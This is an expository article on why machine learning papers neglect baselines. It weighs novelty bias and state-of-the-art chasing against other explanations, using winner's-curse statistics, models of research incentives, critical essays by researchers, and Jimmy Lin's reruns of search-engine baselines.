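# Novelty bias and state-of-the-art chasing as causes of neglected baselines

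## What a neglected baseline is and how it could come about

In machine learning, a baseline is the existing or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one. Most papers that propose a method rely on such a comparison, because a score of 84% means little without the scores of the alternatives. A neglected baseline is a relevant baseline that researchers leave out, run without proper tuning, or replace with a weaker or outdated one. Critics inside the field often attribute this neglect to incentives, arguing that journals, conferences and employers favour new methods and record scores, which gives researchers little reason to make the old method look good. The same complaint has appeared in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. It is harder to establish that incentives cause the neglect than to establish that it occurs.

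In an invented example, a team builds a new classifier that sorts customer messages into complaints and everything else, and it labels 84% of 2,000 test messages correctly. The team also runs an older, widely used classifier with its default settings, which gets 81%, and reports a gain of three points. Some months later, somebody spends a week adjusting how fast the old classifier learns, how long it trains and how heavily the training penalises complexity, and it gets 84.5%.

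The 2,000 labelled messages and the accuracy score together make up a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community adopts as its shared way of comparing methods. The model with the best score is the state of the art, or SOTA. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the procedure: the data is split into a training set and a test set, model builders can do anything with the training set, and they compete to rank highest on the test set. If nobody had reported more than 81% before, the new paper raised the state of the art to 84%, and the old classifier then regained the top score with 84.5%.

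The week's work was tuning, which means choosing the settings that a training procedure does not learn. Careful researchers try settings on a separate portion of the data, the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. If the person had picked the settings by looking at the test messages, the 84.5% would be too high.

An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. Suppose the new classifier differs from the old one in two ways, an extra layer and a longer training schedule. The team removes the layer, keeps the schedule and still gets 83.8%. The layer added 0.2 points, or four messages, and nearly all the rest of the gain came from the longer schedule, which the old classifier could have used too. An ablation can therefore reveal a neglected baseline, because the stripped-down version is close to the old method with proper training.

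The half-point difference between 84% and 84.5% is ten messages. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points (the square root of 0.84 × 0.16 / 2,000), so the two are best treated as a tie. The three-point gap in the paper is 60 messages, or about two and a half standard errors of the difference if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, and it would pass an ordinary significance test. But Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) point out in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that such a test measures the variation within one setup and does not show whether anyone set the method up well.

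### Three forms of neglect

The team might have left out the old classifier and reported its own 84% beside the results of a few other new neural networks. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, 2026) describes numerous cases in the physical and life sciences where apparent progress turned out to be an artifact of missing baselines. Omitting a baseline matters even when the new method beats it. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a simple linear classifier reaches 95% and a very complex one reaches 97%. A reader who sees only the 97% cannot judge whether the two extra points justify the added complexity.

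The 81% in the example illustrates an untuned baseline. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that baselines may end up weak if authors do not choose them by the same selection procedure as the new model. Usually, authors search thoroughly for the best settings for their own model and leave the others at their defaults. Baselines can also be neglected in speed comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, write about neural networks that approximate the equations of fluid flow. A conventional solver can run faster at lower accuracy, so it looks slow next to a rough neural approximation if authors run it at very high precision. McGreivy and Hakim want comparisons at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and remark that otherwise a method could appear orders of magnitude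 faster than itself.

Or the team might have compared its method with an eight-year-old one that scores 76%, and claimed an eight-point improvement. Every number in that paper could be correct and the old method perfectly tuned. But readers would tend to assume that the old method was the previous state of the art, since that is what baselines in such papers conventionally represent, according to *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022).

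Someone who knows the literature can spot a missing or outdated baseline by reading the paper, but people usually discover an undertuned one only by rerunning it. Any count of neglected baselines based on reading alone is therefore likely to miss some undertuned ones.

### The causal claim

Essays such as Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) helped popularize the claim that rewards cause researchers to neglect baselines. This claim has two parts.

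One cause is novelty bias, where reviewing or rewards favor new methods over known ones that perform equally well or better. Rendle and colleagues, who work on recommender systems (software that predicts what a user will like), argue that a good result from a well-known method brings little reward and is hard to publish, so researchers put little effort into getting one. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, describes a related habit called the "complexity premium", in which reviewers often mistake size and intricacy for depth, so a simple baseline looks less serious by comparison.

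The other part is SOTA chasing, the practice of pursuing and judging research chiefly by whether it beats the best reported score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows Hardt's phrase "iron rule" to describe how the case for a new algorithm depends largely on outperforming the state of the art. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise attributes the pursuit of top scores to strong professional incentives. If publication requires a win, the team has little to gain from spending a week tuning the old classifier, unless a reviewer is likely to check. If the classifier stays below 84%, the paper is about as publishable as before, and if it passes 84%, the paper can no longer be published.

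Each pressure can exist without the other. In a contest that rewards the lowest error regardless of method, a tuned old classifier is a good entry. Rendle and colleagues use the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings, as their example of such a setting. At a venue that publishes new ideas whether or not they beat anything, authors could report the old classifier's 84.5% beside their own method's 84% without endangering their paper, though they would get no credit for the week of tuning. Neglect should be worst where both pressures hold, because that week of work threatens the author's paper and nobody else could publish the tuning as a paper.

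McGreivy and Hakim add that researchers have a reason to neglect strong baselines that goes beyond any single paper. Careers in scientific machine learning depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful to science, and a strong baseline that outperforms a machine learning method casts doubt on the whole area.

### Other explanations

The team may not have known that a stronger baseline was available. Perhaps nobody there had used the old classifier seriously, or a better one existed in a neighbouring field. McGreivy and Hakim attribute part of the problem in their own area to a lack of expertise, and they note that even people with years of experience designing solvers find it hard to predict which will do best on a given equation.

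Limited computing power is another possible cause. If the old classifier has three settings worth adjusting and the team tries five values of each, that makes 125 combinations. Repeating each one five times to average out luck takes 625 training runs, and doing this for four baselines takes 2,500. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) describes computing resources as a barrier to publication in several subfields, and a group with barely enough compute to train its own model will not train its rivals' hundreds of times. But a shortage of compute should leave both the new method and the baselines badly tuned, so it does not by itself explain why the baselines are tuned less. Part of the imbalance arises without any decision, because researchers tune their own method throughout the months they spend developing it.

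The team may also have copied the 81% from an earlier paper without ever running the old classifier. The academic guide *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) advises caution with any comparison based on published figures, because the earlier authors may have split the data differently or tuned less. Copying can also inflate counts of weak baselines. If the 81% came from one team's mistake and twenty papers repeat it, a survey will count twenty weak baselines.

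Honest error can also lead to a neglected baseline. Minhas and colleagues warn that small bugs in evaluation code can produce large errors in reported performance. Rendle and colleagues list choices that searches for good settings often leave out, such as recentring the data, shuffling it, stopping early or starting from particular initial values. Someone experienced with a method may find these too trivial to write down, and an outsider may never guess them. Because authors know their own method best, such mistakes will tend to hurt the baseline more than the new method, even if nobody stands to gain.

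The team also checks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Had the old classifier scored 88%, they would have searched their own code for a bug, but it scored 81%, as they had hoped, and they moved on. Hullman and colleagues describe the same problem in psychology, where analysts who make choices after seeing the results can push them towards a preferred conclusion without noticing anything improper. Honest error is hard to separate from a response to rewards here, because which errors the team finds depends on the result they hope for.

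### What authors do and what gets published

A publication filter is the selection of which finished studies get published. It can fill the literature with weak comparisons even if no author cares about rewards.

Suppose 100 teams each have a new method that is exactly as good as the old classifier when properly tuned. Seventy teams tune the old classifier fully and find no gain. The other thirty accidentally undertune it and find a gain of three points. Reviewers accept 60% of the papers that report a gain and 10% of those that don't, so 18 weak comparisons and 7 sound ones are published. Weak comparisons make up 30% of the studies run but 72% of those published.

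Smaldino and McElreath (2016) extend the idea from papers to careers in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, which focuses on false-positive findings across the sciences. Some research habits lead to more publications, and students and admirers copy the habits of successful laboratories. Poor methods can spread this way without anyone cheating or planning it, and, they write, even when researchers do not respond directly to incentives. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) argue that this decline is not inevitable, using a model in which laboratories can put effort into theory.

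The filter is still a product of novelty bias and SOTA chasing, so evidence for it supports the view that rewards matter, but not the accusation that authors skimp on baselines because they want to win. The remedies also differ. Appeals to authors' consciences would leave the filter in place, whereas the registered reports that McGreivy and Hakim recommend would remove much of it, because reviewers judge the design before anyone has results.

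### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Saying that rewards cause neglect means that researchers would neglect baselines less if the rewards changed and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole field, so the evidence has to come from comparisons that approximate it. One useful kind is the neutral comparison, run by people who proposed none of the methods being compared.

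| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors respond to rewards | Similar researchers tune known methods well where only the score pays, and badly where novelty pays | Neglect is as common in neutral comparisons as in papers that propose a method |
| Publication filter | Weak comparisons are more common in accepted papers than in rejected or unpublished ones | Reviewers treat the same study alike with and without a win |
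| Ignorance | Neglect fades once the strong baseline becomes well known | Authors cite the stronger method and do not run it |
| Cost | Neglect rises with the price of running the baseline | Authors skip baselines that train in seconds |
| Copied numbers | One baseline figure recurs across many papers | Teams that reran the baseline also got low scores |
| Honest error | Across all finished studies, mistakes favour the old method about as often as the new | Mistakes favour the new method even when authors know both equally well |

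A count of weak baselines is consistent with every row of the table. So is a rerun in which the tuned old method wins, since it shows that somebody neglected the baseline but not why. Neutral comparisons also need care, because the people who run them may have more time and more experience with the old methods than the original authors had. A better baseline score could therefore reflect their expertise as much as their lack of a stake in the result.

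The explanations can also reinforce one another. If venues rewarded well-tuned versions of known methods, somebody would have published good settings for the old classifier, and the next team could tune it in an afternoon. An author who skips tuning today because it takes a week may be right about the time, but it may take that long because venues don't reward such work.

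## Models of why a weak comparison pays

A formal model can show whether it is coherent to explain neglected baselines by rewards, but it cannot prove that rewards cause them, because the modeler builds the rewards in. Smaldino and McElreath defend their model on the ground that an argument that fails in theory cannot be the correct explanation, whatever the evidence. Models also help estimate how much researchers gain from a careless comparison and which changes would remove that gain.

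### The winner's curse

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells an argument from 1971 by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who tried to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Several companies bid for a tract whose oil is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates of its value are right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the tract's value. The winner then either loses money or earns less than it expected.

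Individual bidders don't need to be too optimistic for this to happen. Thaler describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

A careful bidder allows for the winner's curse by bidding below their estimate, and lower still when there are many rivals, because the highest of fifty estimates is likely to be further above the true value than the highest of three. Economists disagree about how well real bidders do this. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated an average loss of $192,128 on 1,223 Gulf leases, whereas Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that firms would have made profits on the same sales. But they also found that 12 of the 18 firms they studied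 most closely would have earned more by lowering all their bids.

The same error appears whenever people choose the best of several uncertain estimates and then report that estimate. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) uses job-training programmes as an example. An evaluator is more likely to pick a programme when chance has raised its measured effect, so the measured effect of the chosen programme is too high on average, and the usual confidence intervals can be wrong. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) applies the argument to the machine learning model that scores best in a test. Sculley and colleagues had already borrowed the phrase "winner's curse" for machine learning in 2018. According to *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022), the estimates near the top of a league table are too high and those near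 the bottom too low.

Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli (2008), in *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science*, apply the winner's curse to journals. Studies of one question may be right on average, but journals may prefer those with the most spectacular results. The winner of an auction pays for the overestimate, whereas journals suffer little from publishing an exaggerated result, and the harm falls on readers such as doctors, patients and other scientists. Young and colleagues cite a check of the 49 most-cited papers on medical treatments from 1990 to 2004. By 2005, a quarter of the randomised trials and five of the six non-randomised studies had been contradicted or found to be exaggerated by later research. They admit that there is little direct evidence about how publishing works, and that economists still debate how much the curse matters in practice.

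Readers are also worse placed than bidders, who often know roughly how many rivals they have. Readers can make the same correction only if authors report how many attempts they made. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave artificial intelligence methods as an example of an area where researchers are still experimenting with their analysis methods and report only the "best" results.

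### Two equally good methods

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good. Scores vary slightly between training runs because the starting values and data order are random, and the scores of both methods come from the same distribution. A team runs the new method m times and the baseline n times, and reports the best score for each.

The new method then wins with probability m/(m+n). All m+n scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and m of them belong to the new method. This holds for any distribution as long as ties are negligible.

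The size of the win depends on the distribution. If scores follow a normal curve, the average best of k runs, in standard deviations above the mean, is the integral of x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1), where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. This is 0 for one run, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The results below divide 20 runs between the two methods, with margins calculated from unrounded figures.

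| Runs (new method / baseline) | Chance that the new method wins | Average best, new method | Average best, baseline | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 50% | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 15 / 5 | 75% | 1.74 | 1.16 | 0.57 |
| 19 / 1 | 95% | 1.84 | 0 | 1.84 |

A team that runs its new method 19 times and the baseline once, then reports the best run of each, will typically report about 83.8% against 82%, even if both methods average 82% with a standard deviation of one point between runs. Each run moved from the baseline to the new method raises the team's chance of winning by five percentage points, so a team that cared only about winning would run the baseline once. A team that doesn't care about winning can end up with the same split just by developing its own method.

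The team reported the best of its 19 runs, and that run's luck doesn't carry over to a new one. If somebody trains each method once more from new random starting values, both score 82% on average and the new method wins half the time. But reusing the original random numbers can reproduce the lucky score, and repeating the whole procedure, with the best of 19 runs against a single run, reproduces the advantage.

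Anyone who adopts the new method because of this paper loses no accuracy, since the two methods are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overstating the value of the chosen option from "regret", the loss from failing to choose the best one. Regret is zero here, but readers are harmed because they overestimate progress and may adopt a more complex method than they need.

Equal effort doesn't solve the problem when many groups are at work. Suppose ten groups each test a new method that is no better than the baseline, and each group runs both methods ten times and compares the best runs. The new method has a 50% chance of winning in each group, so the chance that it wins in at least one is 99.9%, and on average it wins in five. In those five, the new method's best run averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the baseline's best averages 1.21, because chance has raised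 the first and lowered the second.

If all ten groups compare fairly and journals publish only wins, readers will see about five improvements of 0.66 standard deviations, none of them real. If all ten instead gave their own method 19 runs and the baseline one, readers would see nine or ten improvements of nearly 2 standard deviations. Fair comparisons therefore halve the number of false improvements and cut their size by two thirds, but journals still publish the ones that remain.

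### Luck and withheld tuning

In this example the runs differ only by chance. In practice a team also changes settings between runs, and some settings really are better than others. Suppose every run uses a different setting, the true quality of the settings has variance τ², and chance adds variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the share of the margin that remains when the same settings are rerun is τ²/(τ²+σ²).

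When chance and settings contribute equally to the variation, half of the margin of 1.84 standard deviations remains, or 0.92. When all the variation comes from the settings, the whole margin remains. The new method is still no better than the baseline, because the baseline would have gained as much from 19 tries of its own.

Rerunning the original experiment therefore shows whether a result was due to luck, but not whether the baseline was left untuned. The old customer-message classifier would keep scoring about 81% on reruns with its default settings until somebody spent the week tuning it.

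### Poor methods that spread without intent

The example covers a single comparison or round of comparisons. Smaldino and McElreath model how research habits change over many rounds when publications determine whose habits survive. They simulate 100 laboratories for a million rounds. Each laboratory has a power, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort between 1 and 100, which represents how careful it is. In each round, a laboratory may start testing a new hypothesis, and one in ten of these hypotheses is true.

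Greater effort e lowers the laboratory's false-positive rate, which is W/(1 + (1−W)e) for a laboratory with power W. It also takes time, so the laboratory starts a study in any given round with probability 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e). Journals in the model accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

At the end of each round, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most credit from its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its habits, occasionally with a small random change. No laboratory changes its methods in order to publish more.

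Every laboratory begins with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. By the model's formulas, it starts a study in 62.5% of rounds and gets a positive result in 12.5% of its studies, so it publishes about 8 papers per 100 rounds, 36% of them false. A laboratory with an effort of 1 starts a study every round, has a false-positive rate of 67% and publishes 68 papers per 100 rounds, 88% of them false. When power is fixed and effort can change, low-effort laboratories leave more descendants, so average effort falls and false discoveries rise.

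Tuning a baseline counts as effort in this sense because it takes time and makes a false improvement less likely. If the model applies even roughly to machine learning, weak baselines could become standard practice in the same way.

Smaldino and McElreath believe the result is robust as long as negative results are harder to publish or laboratories can produce more by putting in less effort. Both conditions seem plausible for machine learning. But Smaldino and McElreath did not run a full sensitivity analysis, and all their runs use the same base rate of true hypotheses and assume that effort reduces output by the same amount.

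### Effort as a career investment

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, model scientists who respond to rewards, consciously or not. Each scientist has the resources to collect 2,000 samples and decides how to divide those resources between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which test earlier findings. The scientist also decides how many samples to put into each exploratory study.

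Journals publish exploratory studies only if the result is statistically significant. They also publish some confirmatory studies that find nothing, because these are large enough to be informative, and they are more likely to accept larger studies in general. The value of the resulting publications to the scientist's career is

V = γ·N_E + 1 − e^(−φ(N_E + N_C)),

where N_E and N_C are the numbers of exploratory and confirmatory papers. The bonus for each novel finding is γ, and φ sets how quickly additional papers lose their value. A hiring committee that reads only a candidate's few best papers and wants them to be striking corresponds to high values of both.

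Higginson and Munafò then search for the strategy with the highest V. With parameter values from the scientific literature, that strategy is to spend most of the effort on novel findings and run small studies with only 10% to 40% power. Under this strategy, about half of the published conclusions are wrong.

Small studies can produce more publishable findings per observation than large ones. In one of Higginson and Munafò's standard cases, one in five of the effects that scientists look for is real. At 15% power, 7% of exploratory studies reach significance (3% are true positives and 4% are false positives). At 80% power, 20% do. But raising power from 15% to 80% takes about nine times as many observations, so the small studies yield roughly three times as many publishable findings per observation, and more than half of these are false. The fixed resources needed to set up a study and the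 journals' preference for larger studies both narrow this gap. Higginson and Munafò calculate that the best sample size would quadruple if false positives earned no credit.

Higginson and Munafò point out that their figure of about 50% correct findings is close to the roughly 40% of psychology findings that the Open Science Collaboration replicated in 2015. This is weak support for their mechanism, because Smaldino and McElreath's model also produces a literature full of errors, even though its laboratories never respond to rewards. If the rewards changed, Higginson and Munafò's scientists would adjust as soon as they noticed, while Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories would improve only as new ones replaced the old.

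### Changing the conditions

If outsiders set the baseline's score, for instance because a benchmark's organisers tune the baseline themselves, authors can no longer undertune it, but they can still run their own method as often as they like. If the organisers report the best of ten runs, a team with an equally good method wins half the time with ten runs and 80% of the time with forty. Companies that privately test many versions of a model before submitting one to a public leaderboard gain the same advantage. If the organisers ran the baseline only once, 19 runs would be enough to beat it 95% of the time, as before. A contest like the Netflix Prize avoids some of this problem, because it also rewards a better-tuned old method.

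The state-of-the-art score becomes harder to beat over time even if no method improves. Suppose the record is the best of 100 earlier runs by equally good methods. On average it lies 2.5 standard deviations above their mean score, and a new team that runs an equally good method ten times will beat it 9% of the time (10/110). That team can do more runs, or it can compare its method with something weaker than the record.

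The risk of refutation does not favour fair comparisons when the two methods are equally good. Suppose that a published win is worth 1 to its authors, and that others refute it with probability q, reducing the authors' reputation by c. A team that splits its runs 19/1 between the new method and the baseline can then expect 0.95(1−qc), and a team that splits them 10/10 can expect 0.5(1−qc). The lopsided split has the higher expected value until qc reaches 1, and above that point nobody gains by publishing a win. The fair team has no advantage because its lucky wins are just as false as anyone else's. If some new methods were really better, the penalty would favour fair comparisons, since a fair team's wins would hold up more often.

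Smaldino and McElreath tested that case in a model where every replication was publishable and worth half as much as a novel result, and where a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the finding. Effort still collapsed. Forcing half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but did not stop it. They explained this with a simpler simulation of 50 careful and 50 careless laboratories. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest scores belonged to careless ones that had escaped detection. If the top few laboratories train most of the next generation, their scores matter more than the average.

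*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) corrects part of this result. Kohrt's team rebuilt the model from its written description, without looking at the original code, and found that a bug in the original had made laboratories ignore their own inherited replication rates. In the corrected version, replication spreads until it makes up nearly all research after about 730,000 rounds, because low-effort replications are easy to publish. Effort falls throughout, and eventually careless novel research is rewarded more than replication, so replication declines again. The main conclusion stands, but the corrected model shows that making replications easy to publish can reward careless ones.

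Checking effort directly works better, at least in simulation. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added random audits to the same model. Auditors examined a laboratory's publication record and closed the laboratory if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. Audited laboratories, their parents and their offspring then took more care. Without audits, quality collapsed in 99.8% of simulations. When audits covered 1.94% of papers, 95% of simulations avoided the collapse.

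Most of that benefit depends on the assumption that audits lead people to take more care. In a version with fewer audits, covering 1.35% of papers, 71% of simulations avoided the collapse. This share rose to 90% when auditors closed no laboratories, and fell to 0.4% when audits did not lead anyone to take more care. Barnett and colleagues also assume that auditors can identify every false positive in a laboratory's record, which they call their most questionable assumption. The audits failed completely when all laboratories started with an effort of 50 or 10 instead of 75, so they may only protect a field that is still fairly careful.

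In Higginson and Munafò's model, the share of correct findings rises towards 100% as editors demand larger samples, but beyond a certain point scientists almost stop exploring and the total value of the research falls. The equivalent for baselines would be reviewers who insist on equal tuning. In the example with ten groups, this would remove the advantage of a lopsided split, but at least one group would still almost certainly report a false win. Removing those wins requires journals to publish the losses too. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, extend the 2016 model to ask how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to make a difference. They cite evidence that registered reports contain far more negative results than the general literature.

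Both published models describe the behavioural and biomedical sciences and fit machine learning imperfectly. Neither contains a baseline. Their studies test for an effect against no effect, a comparison that researchers cannot weaken, whereas machine learning researchers choose a baseline and decide how thoroughly to train it. A good replication would also usually expose the false positives in these models, but not a baseline that was left undertuned. For both reasons, the models probably understate how much researchers can gain from a weak comparison. They may also overstate it, because rerunning a small classifier takes an afternoon, so refutations could be more common than under the 1% replication rate that Smaldino and McElreath took from psychology. This applies less to very large models, which few people can afford to retrain.

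## The critical essays by machine learning researchers

Smaldino and McElreath, like Higginson and Munafò, built a preference for striking results into their models. Researchers who submit to machine learning venues and review for them ought to know whether those venues have that preference. Since 2018, several have written essays arguing that the venues do, and that this leads to weak comparisons.

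These essays are expert testimony. A researcher who has submitted and reviewed many papers knows what reviewers ask for, but has to guess why a stranger left a baseline untuned. The essays also come from settings that invite provocation. Lipton and Steinhardt were answering a call for papers from a workshop on debates in machine learning, and they say they don't attempt a full or balanced view. Others wrote for the opinion pages of a newsletter or wrote position papers, which argue for a stance. Most of the essays support their claims with chosen examples rather than a sample of the literature.

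### Winning as a condition of publication

In *Winner's Curse?*, a short paper for the workshop track of ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) suggested that empirical rigour might not have kept up with the field's speed. They put part of the blame on a research and publication culture that "emphasizes wins", meaning demonstrations that a new method beats previous ones on some task or benchmark. They treated it as a truism that a paper needs a win to get into a top venue. If reviewers widely believe this, their belief is some evidence for the claim, but it is not a measurement.

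They also described a fear of being scooped, meaning that another group publishes the same idea first. The need to win already discourages researchers from tuning a baseline, since tuning may shrink the gain. The fear of being scooped adds a second reason, because tuning also delays the paper. A group alone on its problem would feel only the need to win. If the fear of being scooped matters, neglect should be worse in crowded areas, even among venues that reward wins equally.

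Crowding also does harm even when no author is careless. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that many groups working in parallel amount to multiple testing, so some will find a gain by chance even if all of them tune their baselines well. The essay therefore describes the selection of results for publication as well as the temptation for authors.

The essays' evidence consists largely of reruns in which better tuning explained gains that researchers had credited to new designs. One, by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, showed that a well-tuned LSTM, a type of recurrent network from 1997, could beat much newer language models. Lipton and Steinhardt rely on this experiment. The essayists also cite one another. Jimmy Lin, a specialist in search engines, opened his 2018 essay by citing Sculley and colleagues, and Diaz-Rodriguez cites Lipton and Steinhardt. Their agreement therefore partly reflects a shared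 set of examples. Those examples show that baselines were weak, but blaming this on a culture of chasing wins is the essayists' own judgement.

In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) describe a negative result as a failure to reject the usual null hypothesis of an empirical paper, which is that the proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. They believe that such results rarely get through review when the method is new. They add that the field would benefit if researchers re-implemented and benchmarked existing methods and published the results, but that few do so because a novel method requiring the same effort has a much better chance of acceptance.

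Karl and colleagues state the reward explanation clearly but give no count to support it. They label as conjecture their further claim that these incentives keep many interesting ideas from ever being pursued. They also disclose at the start that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results, which they found frustrating. They therefore have a stake in the outcome. Their disclosure is also one of the few pieces of first-hand evidence in these essays that an author was penalized for uncompetitive results, although a paper with weak results may have had other faults too.

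### Novelty and the source of the gain

Lipton and Steinhardt describe four bad habits in machine learning papers. Three concern the writing, in which authors present speculation as explanation, use mathematics to impress and choose misleading terms. The fourth, which is the one relevant to baselines, is that authors often fail to identify where an improvement in their experiments comes from.

A typical case is a paper that proposes several changes at once, beats the baseline and includes no proper ablations. Sometimes a single change produced the whole gain, and sometimes the gain came from tuning that the baseline never received, but readers conclude that every change is necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt remark that such researchers appear to have done more work when they have done less. They also cite a study of a reading-comprehension benchmark built from news articles, in which simpler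 neural networks and linear classifiers outperformed the complicated architectures previously tested on it. Linear classifiers need little computing power, so a lack of it is a poor explanation for their absence from the earlier work.

They attribute this to peer review placing a premium on technical novelty, which they state as fact without a citation. They are more tentative about the effect on authors, writing that many papers emphasise complex models, "perhaps" to satisfy reviewers. When they discuss causes in general, they stress that they are speculating, both about the causes and about whether the habits are becoming more common.

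"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" proposes several causes that have little to do with rewards for novelty. One is complacency, since authors with strong results may feel free to omit the experiments that would explain them, and reviewers may accept a flawed paper because the authors could resubmit it elsewhere unchanged. Another is the field's growth since about 2012, which brought in newcomers who may be more prone to these habits, and reviewers who may be more likely to demand a new architecture or to miss subtle problems. Among new authors, such habits are closer to ignorance than to a calculated response to rewards. The paper also lists misaligned incentives as a cause, but the incentives it discusses under that heading come from journalists and investors, and its examples are mostly about describing algorithms in human terms.

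Lipton and Steinhardt are most persuasive when they write about themselves. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that one of his papers needed more equations. The colleague was explaining how reviewers behave, not defending the system. Steinhardt admits that one of his papers discusses a mathematical concept with limited relevance to the algorithm, which might have made the paper seem deeper. This is direct testimony that researchers adapt papers to what they think reviewers like, but it concerns equations. Lipton and Steinhardt confess to each of the three writing habits they criticize but not to leaving out ablations, so neither testifies to having skimped on an experiment to please a reviewer.

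Diaz-Rodriguez's "complexity premium" extends the same idea from new architectures to size, long training pipelines and elaborate theory. He gives no counts to support it and illustrates it with an invented study of how language models stick to the topic of a prompt. In its made-up reviews, the referees want newer models, longer prompts, a leaderboard gain and a sweep over every possible similarity measure. Many researchers will recognise these reviewers, but an invented example cannot show how common they are.

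He also disagrees with the earlier essays about what to do. He counts exhaustive ablations among the demands that favour rich laboratories, whereas Lipton and Steinhardt list ablation among the practices common to the strongest empirical papers. They grant that it can be impractical when computing power is short, but estimate that their standards often take only a few extra days of experiments. The disagreement is mostly about whose experiments are being considered, since a few days is plausible for a small classifier but wrong for a model that takes a month to train. A rule that every baseline needs full tuning would be much harder on researchers whose models take that long.

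### Jimmy Lin's two papers

Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, went further than the other essayists by running the baselines himself. He works in information retrieval, the study of how search engines rank documents, and he doubted that the neural ranking models then popular were better than keyword search, at least for researchers without the huge logs of queries and clicks that search companies collect.

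Lin took two papers from the previous two months that reported results on Robust04, a standard collection of news articles with 250 search topics. He left both papers anonymous and sent their authors a draft. Then he tuned three old methods. BM25 and query likelihood score a document by the query words it contains. RM3, a form of query expansion, picks out characteristic words from the top documents of a first search and adds them to the query for a second search. Lin searched the settings exhaustively, trying 760 combinations for BM25 alone. He measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents come near the top.

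| System | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' keyword baseline | 0.2499 | 0.238 |
| Authors' strongest baseline without a neural network | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| Authors' best neural model | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 | 0.2526 | 0.2528 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 (two ways of tuning) | 0.2954 and 0.2973 | 0.2991 and 0.2956 |

Paper 2 fits the standard picture of a neglected baseline. It describes its baselines as very strong and reports a gain of 0.034 over an off-the-shelf BM25 that scored 0.238. Tuning BM25 alone closes more than 40% of that gap, and adding RM3 puts BM25 well ahead of every neural model in the paper. In its defence, the paper's main experiments used a different collection, and it included Robust04 chiefly for context.

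Paper 1 is more interesting because its authors were careful. Their query-likelihood baseline scored 0.2499, against 0.2496 for Lin's, and he says they tuned it well. They also included RM3, but they built it on query likelihood, whereas Lin built his on BM25, which is slightly better on this collection. Using BM25 and tuning RM3 erased nearly all of the claimed advantage, although the neural model stayed a little ahead on the share of relevant documents in the top twenty. The choice of query likelihood looks like a reasonable decision that happened to favour them, and that they had no reason to revisit once they were ahead. Nothing in this case suggests that they were trying to keep a baseline weak.

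The results Lin reproduces from the two papers do not include the best scores already known for the collection. A 2014 method had reached 0.3277, and the top system in the original 2004 evaluation had reached 0.3331. So even Lin's tuned baselines were well short of the state of the art, and he says they should count only as a minimum.

Lin chose his two example papers himself, so they cannot show how common the problem is. He acknowledges this, claiming only that such papers exist and are easy to find. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he ran everything on Anserini, a search toolkit his group develops, and recommends that the field adopt the software underneath it. His skill with keyword search is one reason his baselines did better than other people's, so other researchers' weaker baselines may reflect a lack of that skill rather than pressure to win.

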